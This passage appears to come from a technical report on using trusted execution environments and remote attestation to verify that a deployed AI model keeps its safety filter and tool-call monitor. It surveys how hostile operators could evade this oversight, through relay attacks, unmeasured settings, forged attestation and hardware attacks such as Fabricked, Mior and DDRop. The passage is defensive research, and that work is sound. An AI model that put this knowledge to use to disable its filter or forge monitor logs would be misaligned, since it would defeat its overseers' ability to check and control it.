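NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* combines a processor's TEE with a confidential Hopper or Blackwell GPU. The model weights arrive encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key once both the processor and the GPU have passed attestation. The GPU's protection therefore depends partly on the processor's. SecurityWeek reported that attackers who extract attestation keys from the processor can use them to compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection.

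Large models are harder to isolate because they don't fit on one GPU. Intermediate results pass between the GPUs throughout each answer and could reveal something about the prompt, so every link and switch they cross needs either encryption or a place inside the trusted boundary. The guest also has to check every GPU before sending it any weights. A model that spans several servers needs several guests and a network between them. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect that network, so applications have to set up their own encrypted connections.

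*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) leaves the host's processor out of the boundary altogether by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator. The model and the prompt reach the accelerator encrypted. Before decrypting them, it cuts off the host's access to the relevant part of its memory. It also checks the operations that the host has scheduled, because a hostile host could otherwise add an instruction to copy the weights out. The accelerator encrypts the results before the host can access them.

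With prompts of about 2,000 tokens, this slowed inference by 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% for one with 8 billion. The slowdown was probably smaller for the larger model because it spends much longer computing, while the amount of text to encrypt hardly changes. These measurements come from a single accelerator, so they aren't a good guide to a model that constantly exchanges data between many chips.

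The Ascend design has a smaller trusted computing base than NVIDIA's because it doesn't rely on a processor's TEE or a guest's operating system. But it suits confidentiality better than oversight. In the running case, the filter and monitor are ordinary programs in the guest, so they would run on the untrusted host. The developer would have to move them to the accelerator or to a different machine it trusts.

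### What the operator keeps

Even if all of this works perfectly, the operator still schedules the guest and can starve it or end it.

The operator also controls interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event. A hostile hypervisor could send false interrupts to confuse the guest's kernel. SEV-SNP has optional modes that restrict the hypervisor to a single signal that something has happened, and the guest then decides how to respond. TDX blocks the host from directly injecting most of the signals that report errors. Under both systems, the host can still delay a signal, and the guest cannot prevent it.

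The operator still controls most disks and network cards. Memory protection doesn't extend to storage, so the operator can replace the guest's disk with an older copy even if the disk is encrypted. The operator can also see who is communicating, when, and how much, even if the network traffic is encrypted. If a user sends a long prompt and gets a very short reply, the operator might reasonably guess that the filter blocked the request.

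The clock is a partial exception. Newer AMD processors can provide a time counter that the hypervisor can't speed up or slow down, so the monitor can measure the time between two tool calls. The monitor still has to get the date from outside the guest. Asad and colleagues list the counter among the features that attestation doesn't directly cover, so an overseer can't simply check the attestation report for it.

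### Side channels

Side channels arise because a program's behavior usually varies slightly with the secrets it handles. Ordinary attackers have to pick these differences out of a lot of noise, but the host can create nearly ideal conditions for measuring them. It can temporarily block a page of the guest's memory to learn when the guest tries to use it. Wilke describes how a host can also set a timer to interrupt the guest after every instruction. If the filter's code for blocked requests is on a different page from its code for allowed ones, the operator could find out which prompts the filter blocks without decrypting any of them.

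Ciphertext can leak information too, because SEV-SNP and TDX always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. A host that can read the ciphertext can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. Wilke used such patterns to recover encryption keys on SEV-SNP. AMD's ciphertext hiding addresses this problem.

Programmers can write code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. This is practical for a small cryptographic library, such as the one that signs the monitor's log, but Wilke considers it infeasible for everything in a virtual machine. TDX has a built-in defence against interrupting the guest after every instruction, but he found a way around it and a weaker variant of the attack that it didn't cover. The defence also doesn't stop the page-blocking method.

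A side channel doesn't let the operator alter anything directly, but it can expose a key that does, such as the monitor's signing key.

### Chip vendors and cloud providers as the root of trust

SEV-SNP and TDX depend on keys and circuits that a chip vendor controls, while other TEEs depend on the cloud provider's software. The best-known example is AWS Nitro Enclaves, in which a customer sets aside some of a rented virtual machine's memory and processor cores. Amazon's hypervisor uses these to run a separate guest that even the customer's administrators can't log in to. Amazon also signs the attestation.

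This isolation protects the guest well against the customer's staff and against Amazon employees with only ordinary tools. It can't exclude Amazon itself, because Amazon can replace the hypervisor that enforces it. The outside review of Nitro is evidence about the design Amazon submitted, but a customer still has to trust Amazon to keep running that design.

Software can isolate a guest without requiring the customer to trust the provider. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Tyche, a small monitor that runs beneath the provider's hypervisor and limits what the hypervisor can access. A separate security chip records which monitor started with the machine, so a customer can detect a substitute. Tyche doesn't need TEE hardware, and a language model ran about 2% slower on it than on ordinary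 Linux. But it relies on access rules and doesn't encrypt memory, and its threat model excludes physical attacks.

The table sets the two commercial approaches against the four levels of operator power.

| Operator's power | Rooted in the chip vendor (SEV-SNP, TDX) | Rooted in the provider's hypervisor (Nitro Enclaves) |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator tools | Excluded | Excluded |
| Hypervisor and firmware | Excluded by design, except for side channels | Not excluded, because the hypervisor enforces the isolation |
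| Physical access | Stops someone who removes a memory module and reads it, but not someone who tampers with a running machine | Not excluded if the provider is the attacker |
| Vendor's keys | Not excluded | Not excluded, since the provider holds the signing keys |

The two columns differ mostly in the second row, and for a large cloud provider the difference is smaller than it looks. Asad and colleagues point out that a customer who uses SEV-SNP typically distrusts the provider's software but trusts the same company not to tamper with the running hardware. That may be sensible if the customer is worried about a dishonest employee or a hacked hypervisor. An inspector who suspects the company itself has much less reason to make that distinction.

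## Attestation: proving which code is running

Memory isolation protects any guest the operator starts, even one whose filter threshold has been changed from 0.8 to 1.1. An attestation report lets a remote party (the *verifier*) check which software is inside the protected memory. This check is more effective if the operator can't run the model without passing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ensure this by withholding the decryption key for the model's weights until the guest passes.

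### Preparing the guest

In the running example, the developer builds a disk image of the guest, including the filter's settings file but not the weights. It calculates the measurement this image should produce and adds it to a list of approved values. It then encrypts the weights, uploads them to the cloud provider's storage, and places the decryption key in a *key service*, a program that stores keys and releases them only when set conditions are met.

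The operator can read the image before launch, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat it as a generic loader that, after starting, fetches the encrypted weights and requests the key.

The measurement has to cover every layer of software under the filter. In *measured boot*, each layer hashes the next one before starting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design records the hashes in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. If a register holds *r* and the next component is *m*, the new value is

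*r*′ = *H*(*r* ‖ *H*(*m*))

where ‖ joins two values end to end. A component that has already started can't erase its own hash, and the final value depends on every component and on their order.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a slightly different chain, in a system meant to summarise users' messages on Meta's servers without giving Meta access to them. AMD's Secure Processor measures the guest's firmware, kernel, start-up options and a small initial file system. That file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks it during start-up. If an administrator changed the filter's threshold to 1.1, the main file system's hash would change and the check would fail. Updating the expected hash to match would alter the initial file system, and therefore the measurement in the report.

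### From challenge to key

The guest has started and needs the key to decrypt the weights. The exchange below combines the key service from Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the challenge and certificate checks in Meta's design.

1. **Challenge.** The guest contacts the key service through a proxy on the host. The key service replies with a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. **Report.** The guest generates a temporary key pair. It asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies a hash of the nonce and the new public key to go in it. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the launch settings, then signs the report with a key unique to the chip.
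3. **Certificate chain.** The key service checks the signature against the chip's certificate. An intermediate AMD key signed that certificate, and AMD's root key signed the intermediate key's. The key service has its own copy of the root key, so the host can't substitute another.
4. **Comparison.** The key service looks for the measurement on its approved list. It also checks that the nonce and public key match, that debugging is off, and that the firmware isn't too old.
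5. **Release.** The key service encrypts the weights' key with the guest's temporary public key and sends it back. The host carries the message but can't read it. The guest decrypts the key, then the weights.

If the administrator has changed the threshold, the fourth step fails and the weights stay encrypted. The operator can still run the altered guest, but the guest has no model to serve. ANSSI likewise recommends tying decryption to attestation cryptographically.

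Small omissions in this exchange can make attestation fail. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found that its attestation reports contained no nonce or timestamp (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An attacker who broke into one guest once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta now includes a random number from the client in every report.

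The WhatsApp client also accepted the firmware version given in the attestation report, so old firmware with a known vulnerability could have reported a newer version. AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from the firmware version and includes that version in the key's certificate, so Meta changed the client to read the version from the certificate.

### Where the key service runs

Whoever administers the key service can release the key without any attestation at all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for it.

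The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient because it may already be able to check the provider's attestation reports. But an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, give themselves permission with a simple policy edit, and decrypt them. The provider could also bypass the policy, so it doesn't protect the weights from a hostile provider.

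A key service on the developer's own machine removes that risk, but the developer then has to build and secure it and write code to validate attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong. The third location is inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND, a research organisation, effectively requires this for models that need its two highest security levels. Storing the key there is awkward on some current platforms because the protected guest has no permanent storage.

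For a developer who distrusts its cloud provider, the second option is probably the most practical. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. This gives the developer some control over new launches, since a guest without the key can't load the weights, but it doesn't take the key back from a guest already running.

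### What the measurement leaves out

Anything a guest loads without hashing can change the filter's behaviour without changing the measurement. Suppose the developer expects to adjust the threshold often, and keeps the settings file on a separate disk to avoid approving a new measurement each time. The administrator can then set the threshold to 1.1, as before, and the guest will still pass attestation.

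Trail of Bits found gaps of this kind in WhatsApp's system. After the hardware took the measurement, the guest loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load an extra library. An insider at Meta could have used it to run code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have been valid. In the running case, the extra library could replace the function that compares the filter's score with 0.8.

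Another gap involved ACPI tables, which the host uses to describe the available hardware to the guest's kernel. A hostile hypervisor could have described fake devices that needed access to private memory, and the kernel would have granted it. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) records a related flaw in Contrast, a confidential computing product from Edgeless Systems. The tables can contain small programs, and the guest's kernel ran any that the host supplied.

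Meta dealt with the two gaps differently. Its bootloader now verifies the tables, so tampering with them alters the measurement. The environment variables stay outside the measurement, but the guest rejects dangerous ones and allows only harmless characters in the rest. The developer can likewise put the threshold in the measured image, or leave it outside and program the filter to reject any value above 0.8. The second method lets the safety team tighten the filter without a new image. It also lets a hostile operator set the threshold so low that the filter blocks everything, but the operator could stop the service anyway.

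Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four, and chose not to fix the eight others, which were minor. The auditors attribute the problems to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the idea of a TEE, and expect other teams to make the same mistakes. They think tests with deliberately misbehaving components would have found many of the issues.

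A measurement can miss very large inputs such as a model's weights, because measuring a generic loader doesn't identify the model it will load. The developer's key limits the guest to weights that the developer encrypted, but an auditor can't tell from the measurement whether these are the weights it tested or a version trained further since. The loader can fix this by hashing the weights and adding the hash to the attestation report. Meta does this for its models and their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each request.

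Even a complete measurement describes only the guest's state at startup. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the guest's kernel, a new report has a new nonce but the same measurement. The research organisation MITRE and two companies have drafted a framework for checking systems while they run, and invited public comments until the end of August 2026, according to Business Wire's *MITRE, Fr0ntierX and Invary Release the Public Review Draft of the Framework*. Any such check needs protection from the software it examines, since an attacker who controls the kernel could otherwise feed it false answers.

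### Code that nobody has checked

Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If a colluding developer supplied a defective monitor, a valid report would therefore show which monitor was running but not that it was defective.

The measurement covers the finished image rather than the source code, so a developer could show an auditor one set of source code and build the image from another. A *reproducible build* always produces identical bytes from the same source and tools. This lets the auditor read the code, build the image independently, and check that its measurement matches the one in the attestation report.

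Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that every stage of the build must be reproducible, including compiling the program and packaging it as a guest image. A single date embedded in a file can change the hash. Where a build can't be reproduced, they suggest comparing the compiled program with its source using analysis tools, or adopting an image that a third party has built and vetted. They warn that the other parties lose their assurance if one party controls the build, even if nobody has hacked the build machine. The compiler and libraries also need vetting, because a reproducible build will reproduce any backdoor they introduce.

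Firmware below the guest raises the same problem. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that AMD's SEV firmware, Intel's TDX modules and Arm's Trusted Firmware are now open source.

Most users won't rebuild an operating system before sending a prompt, so they need someone else to check the code. A public release log makes this possible. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to such a log. A device communicates only with servers whose attested measurements match an entry. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, from the same blog, emphasises that the user's device, not Apple, determines whether a server is acceptable. Apple has also released the source code of some security components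 and a virtual environment in which researchers can run and inspect the software.

A log keeps Apple from secretly giving one user a special build, because the device would reject an unlisted build and a listed one would be open to inspection. Apple could still publish a bad build, but researchers would have a permanent copy to examine, even if nobody noticed the defect at first.

Cloudflare keeps a similar log for Meta. It isn't based on a Merkle tree, so users rely on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Meta promises eligible researchers access to the binaries but keeps the models and system prompts private. Outsiders can therefore see from the hashes when a model changes, but not what the change does. According to Trail of Bits, Meta has made progress towards letting researchers reproduce its guest images, but full reproducibility remains difficult.

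Publishing a filter is riskier than publishing a message summariser, because anyone could use a copy to practise getting forbidden requests past it. An auditor could instead review the filter confidentially and publish only the hash of the approved version, but users would then have to trust the auditor's reading of the code.

An operator can deliberately start an old release with a known vulnerability and exploit it if the release's hash is still on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The remedy is to revoke the old release's access to keys promptly. Meta issues a list of withdrawn software every three hours, with a signature that expires after 24 hours. The host delivers the list to the guest, so a hostile host could withhold the latest version for up to about a day.

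### A genuine report from another machine

A valid report shows that a genuine guest produced it, but not that this guest is at the other end of the verifier's connection.

An operator can mount a *relay attack* by directing a user's connection to an ordinary machine with no filter instead of to the filtered guest. When the user's laptop sends a nonce, the unfiltered machine passes it to a genuine guest, receives a valid report containing it, and returns the report to the laptop. The laptop accepts the report and sends the user's prompt, encrypted, to the unfiltered machine.

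The key release described earlier resists this because the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the public key inside the report, and the machine in the middle can't decrypt it. But users and auditors usually rely on the connection itself. An operator who had the unencrypted weights, perhaps with the developer's help, could keep one compliant guest to answer every auditor's challenge and run the rest of the service without a filter.

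Ordinary secure connections use a protocol called TLS. In its opening exchange, the handshake, the two sides agree on a shared secret and derive their encryption keys from it. Several confidential computing products attest the guest during the handshake and put something in the report to tie it to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven such ties with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Four used a single ingredient:

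- the random number that the client sends in any TLS handshake
- a separate random number for attestation
- a value that TLS can compute before the two sides share a secret
- the server's public key

The other three combined these ingredients. None of the seven prevented relay.

A random number alone does not prevent a relay attack, because the attacker can forward it. If the attestation is tied to the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. Sardar (2026) points out in a set of slides that this tie offers no protection if someone outside the guest has the private key, either because it leaked or because someone supplied it to the guest from outside. A publicly recorded flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, depends on the same condition. In the record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an attacker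 first extracts the guest's temporary private key and then relays the session.

The practical danger is hard to judge. An attacker who can extract a key from the guest has already defeated some of its protection, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) classes ties to the server's certificate as robust and only those based on a nonce alone as weak. But Sardar and colleagues point out that if the guest's random number generator is faulty, an attacker could calculate the key without breaking into the guest. The danger also depends on how long the key lasts. Meta says its guests generate a new key pair for every request, so an attacker would have to obtain the key during the connection they wanted to intercept.

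The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake. Both sides can then derive an extra value, called an *exporter*, from the connection's shared secret, and the guest puts a hash of it in the report. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the guest, with different secrets and different exporters, so a report made for one connection doesn't match the other. Trail of Bits also recommends attesting a value derived from the handshake. The guest's code must also refuse to put values supplied by strangers in its reports, because AMD's firmware signs whatever the guest places in that field without interpreting it.

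Vendors have mostly accepted the finding. Sardar and colleagues' timeline shows that Cocos AI published a high-severity advisory in March 2026 and two critical ones in August. Cocos AI's technical response, *TLS and TEEs*, describes the finding as applying to Cocos AI's own product, Contrast and Meta's system. Edgeless Systems issued an advisory for Contrast in July and a critical one in August, though the researchers still consider it vulnerable. In September, another vendor, Privasys, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its own vulnerable implementation.

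The timeline contains no acknowledgement from Meta. In the August version, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) listed Meta's system as using only the client's random number, the fix Trail of Bits had reported. In the September version, they say Meta's updated specification also includes the server's public key, but they still count the system as vulnerable.

The researchers broke one way of building attested TLS but left the hardware and remote attestation itself intact. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* makes this point in response to headlines that declared confidential computing's core mechanism broken. The point is sound, though Anjuna has an interest in making it because it sells confidential computing software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents an alternative, TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection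 without changes to existing applications or TLS software.

Most attestation doesn't establish where the machine is or who owns it. This allows *diversion attacks*, in which the client's connection goes to a compromised machine instead of the intended one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports such attacks on Intel's attested version of TLS and on a draft internet standard. *TEE Anchor* proposes adding proof that the machine belongs to a particular organisation, on the assumption that the organisation can keep physical attackers out. This proof doesn't help an inspector who suspects the organisation itself.

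### Whoever holds the vendor's keys

An attacker who obtains AMD's intermediate signing key can create a key pair in ordinary software and certify it as belonging to an AMD chip with current firmware. They can then write a report containing the approved measurement, the verifier's nonce and a public key of their own. The report passes every check, and the key service sends them the key to the weights. Neither the nonce nor a reproducible build prevents this, because the attacker can answer the nonce immediately and copy the correct hash.

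The verifier therefore depends on AMD to guard its keys, manufacture honest chips, write sound firmware and distribute authentic certificates. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. Outside reviews of a service may not check whether that trust is justified. The security firm NCC Group (2025), for example, didn't examine how AMD or NVIDIA manage their keys when it reviewed WhatsApp's system. A narrow analysis can also miss weaknesses in the vendors' schemes. Sardar, in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, found that Intel's claimed guarantees of integrity, freshness and secrecy failed once the model included the initialisation phase.

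The keys may belong to the cloud provider instead. Many guests use a *virtual* TPM, which is software that imitates the security component used in measured boot. Sardar (2025), in slides about Microsoft Azure, asks who owns the secret from which the virtual TPM derives its main key, and who signs that key. If the provider owns the secret and signs the key, it is vouching for itself, as Amazon does with Nitro Enclaves.

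A verifier can limit the damage by accepting only chips already on a list. After the audit, Meta added restrictions on which processors to trust, and it now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log. A forged certificate for an unlisted chip would then fail unless someone publicly added it to the log. Because Meta chooses the entries, this protects users better against a thief with AMD's key than against Meta. An inspector could instead record each chip's certificate at installation. Neither register would detect the use of a key extracted from a listed chip, or a report forged through a hardware flaw such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

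### What a valid attestation establishes

If the hardware and the vendor's keys are sound, and the verifier makes every check, a valid attestation of the running case's guest establishes that:

- a genuine processor with acceptable firmware started the guest from the approved image, with debugging off
- every file that the measurement covers had its approved contents when the guest loaded it, including the threshold of 0.8 if the settings file is among them
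- the guest requested the report after the verifier sent its nonce
- only a holder of the guest's temporary private key can read a secret encrypted with the public key in the report

It does not establish that:

- the filter recognises dangerous requests, or the monitor records every tool call
- the guest's memory is still free of tampering after hours of processing prompts
- the guest loaded a particular set of weights, unless the report includes their hash
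- the verifier's connection ends at that guest, unless the report is tied to the connection's shared secret
- the machine is in a particular building or belongs to a particular company
- the monitor's log on the disk is the latest version
- the operator has no other guests running the same model without a filter

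## How well the protection has held against hostile hosts

Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least ten successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's server TEEs. Some needed only software that an operator already controls, a kind of attack the vendors say their products withstand. Others required attaching a device to the server's memory, which the vendors don't claim to protect against.

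### Attacks that need only software

When the machine starts, SEV-SNP depends on the Secure Processor to fill in the Reverse Map Table, which records which guest owns each page of memory. Several attacks interfere with this step. An internal network called Infinity Fabric carries data between the parts of an AMD server chip. Because motherboards differ, the server's boot firmware has to configure some of this network, and the operator controls that firmware. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) showed that altered boot firmware could misdirect the Secure Processor's writes so that they never reached the table. SEV-SNP then started without reporting an error, but the table no longer kept the hypervisor out. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack worked every time.

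The researchers used Fabricked to forge attestation reports and to switch a guest into debug mode after it had passed attestation. Debug mode lets the hypervisor read the guest's memory. In the running case, the administrator could start the approved guest, wait for the key service to release the key to the weights, and then use the same access to change the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 1.1. The key service's check that debugging was off would have passed, because debugging was still off when the check ran.

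Mior, a later attack from ETH Zurich, also left part of the table unprotected. The researchers redirected the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a graphics card they controlled, so the processor's checks succeeded. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a recent EPYC chip, even with ciphertext hiding on. In a second test, the team gave a malicious guest the measurement of a harmless one. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own account, calls the attack software-only because it requires no hardware tampering. It does require a suitable device in the machine, such as the graphics cards common in AI servers.

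Two related attacks achieved the same results in other ways. With BreakFAST, XCA made the Secure Processor switch off the barrier between a guest's memory and attached devices. Staleus made the Secure Processor and the main cores read different contents from the same address, and it required control of only the hypervisor. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) explains that Staleus, BreakFAST and Fabricked have three different root causes. Mior is separate from all three and worked on firmware from both before and after the Fabricked fix. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), broke the table on every generation of AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP.

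Another attack, StackWarp, from Germany's CISPA research centre, exploits the main cores. It lets the host shift the pointer that a guest's programs use to find their working data. The researchers used it to recover a private key from a single faulty signature and to run code in the guest's kernel. Either result would let the operator rewrite the monitor's log. AMD nonetheless rated the flaw medium severity, at 4.6 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Such scores are generally lower for attacks that require administrator privileges, which a hostile operator already has.

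Skyfall leaks data without altering it. A hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, then reads what the guest left in the processor's cache. *SKYFALL* attributes the leak partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of flaws. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test guest, though they had changed the guest's kernel to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could get the same effect by interrupting the guest repeatedly.

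### The root secret on EPYC Milan

AMD designed its attestation keys so that an attacker who broke into old, flawed firmware couldn't sign reports as newer firmware. Every chip has a root secret. If the firmware's security version is *v*, from 0 to 255, the chip's start-up code hashes the root secret 255 − *v* times and gives the firmware only the result, from which the signing key is derived. Version 10 gets the secret hashed 245 times, and version 12 gets it hashed 243 times. Version 12 can compute version 10's value by hashing its own twice more, but version 10 can't reverse the hash to find version 12's. An attacker who breaks into version 10 can therefore sign reports only as version 10 or older, and a verifier can reject those.

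The root secret itself unlocks every version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They first ran their own code on the Secure Processor through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving details. They then found that AMD had protected the chip's permanent settings against reading but not properly against writing. The attack needed no physical access, because they could install old firmware through the baseboard management controller.

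An attacker with the secret can sign a valid report for any firmware version. If the secret was stolen from a Milan chip, even the certificate check that Meta added for WhatsApp would pass.

The table sets out the main software attacks on SEV-SNP. None of them needs bought equipment, apart from Mior's graphics card.

| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee that failed | What the attacker could read or forge | AMD's reply |
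|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Hypervisor | Integrity of the running guest | Private keys, then control of the guest's kernel | Microcode updates in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Secrecy and integrity of memory, attestation | Any guest memory, attestation reports | Advisory with firmware updates |
| Milan root secret (May 2026) | Host software and stored firmware | Honest reporting of the firmware version | Reports for any firmware version | Security brief on the first stage in May 2026 |
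| Staleus (August 2026) | Hypervisor | Secrecy and integrity of memory, attestation | Any guest memory, attestation data | Accepted as in scope, with an advisory |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Secrecy and integrity of memory, attestation | Any guest memory, attestation reports | SEV firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
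| Skyfall (November 2026) | Hypervisor | Secrecy of the guest's state | Register contents, a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |

### Old firmware versions and leaked keys

A patch protects an overseer only if the operator has to install it. The overseer can require this by rejecting attestation reports from older versions. On AMD chips, the Secure Processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main cores' microcode have separate version numbers, so the verifier needs a minimum for each. For example, AMD lists the August update for Mior as SEV firmware and the one for Skyfall as microcode. With those minimums in place, a machine missing either update can't pass attestation.

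Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help until the vendor has a fix. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and it became public the following April. In the meantime, anyone who found the flaw independently could have used it even on a machine with the latest firmware. Customers fared better with StackWarp because AMD released its main updates before the researchers published. The details of Mior became public while server makers were still waiting for part of the fix. A careful verifier would withhold new secrets from affected chips until a fix is available. The StackWarp researchers also advised temporarily disabling hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core, for guests that most need integrity.

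Updating the firmware doesn't recover anything the operator has already taken. If a guest received the key to the weights while its firmware was vulnerable, the developer has to assume the operator may have copied them. The developer can replace the monitor's signing key, but signatures from the vulnerable period are no longer evidence that the log lines are genuine.

On Milan, requiring a minimum firmware version gives little protection because an attacker can forge the reported version. AMD may also struggle to fix the flaw completely with new firmware, since the operator can reinstall the old firmware and the flawed start-up code is permanently part of the chip. The root secret is unique to each chip, so stealing one doesn't expose the others. A verifier could block compromised chips individually if it knew which they were, but it won't know when a hostile operator has extracted a secret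 from its own machine in private. An overseer should probably refuse Milan chips that a suspected operator has ever administered, whatever firmware they report.

AMD offers cloud providers their own signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, to use instead of the chip's. Shen and Qin say the chip's ordinary key protects the delivery of the provider's key, so switching keys doesn't avoid the problem.

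### Attacks that need physical access

The physical attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine. A passive interposer records the encrypted data passing through it, and an active one also changes what the processor reads from memory.

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks. Encrypting the same value at the same address produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can build a dictionary of known values and their ciphertexts, then use it to identify encrypted values passing along the wires. WireTap, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses this method against SGX, including its attestation keys, according to Intel.

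Members of the same group extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they built the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. After observing a fully updated Intel machine produce a single signature, they extracted the key on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend. They could then sign attestation reports about any software on any processor without using a TEE.

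Ciphertext hiding on AMD's newest chips didn't stop researchers from extracting signing keys from a guest, because the encrypted data still crosses the wires to memory. The guest was running a standard cryptographic library written to avoid timing leaks.

TEE.fail also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. With a forged processor report, the researchers could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook without TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. In the running case, the auditor would see valid reports for an approved guest and a genuine GPU, while the model ran without a filter on an ordinary machine elsewhere. The attack doesn't require a fault in NVIDIA's hardware, because the borrowed GPU report is authentic.

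The researchers also targeted Secret, a blockchain network that runs programs inside SGX. Its validators all use the same master key, so the researchers could obtain it by attacking one machine and then read the whole network's confidential data. A developer who gives every guest the same log-signing key takes a similar risk, since a hostile operator at one site could forge logs for all of them.

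Battering RAM is an active attack on the older DDR4 memory. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. After an earlier attack, Intel and AMD had added a start-up check for such duplicates, but this device creates them while the machine is running. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, put the device's cost at under 50 euros. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a real defence would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption.

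In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) extended active attacks to DDR5 with a device that makes memory silently discard a write, so the processor later reads the old value as though it were current. Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP checks that the data it reads is the latest version, so neither detects the attack. The parts cost $159, not counting labour and development. The device runs at full memory speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down. Someone can install it in minutes, and the attacker then works entirely through software.

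In the DDRop attack on TDX, researchers could read another guest's memory by switching that guest into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and they could then restore the altered data so that the guest showed no sign of tampering. They could also start their own guest and overwrite its measurement with that of a legitimate one. Earlier attacks of this kind could only read from an up-to-date TDX system, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, DDRop was the first to break its integrity.

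| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee that failed | What the attacker could read or forge | Cost | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Passive interposer | Secrecy of SGX memory | SGX attestation keys | Intel gives no figure | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Active interposer, DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of memory | Protected memory, SGX attestation keys | Under €50 | Intel: out of scope, but an integrity mode helps |
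| TEE.fail (2025) | Passive interposer and control of the host's software, DDR5 | Secrecy of memory, attestation | Intel attestation keys, reports for any software, signing keys in AMD guests | Under $1,000 | AMD: out of scope, no mitigation planned. Intel: microcode can't fix the encryption |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief visit and control of the host's software, DDR5 | Freshness and integrity of memory, attestation on TDX | TDX guest memory, measurement of the attacker's own TDX guest | $159 in parts | No known change of position |

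Intel and AMD both consider these attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. Intel cites a 2021 paper in which it took this position, and it didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine's owner physically protects it. AMD also considers TEE.fail out of scope. Neither company appears to have changed its position since DDRop became public, although the researchers informed both in advance.

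The vendors' position is consistent, but it creates a problem for overseers. A current Intel machine can report that it is fully up to date even when its owner has the machine's attestation key. The verifier gets no warning, and later updates will probably not fix the problem on existing chips.

### Defences against physical attack

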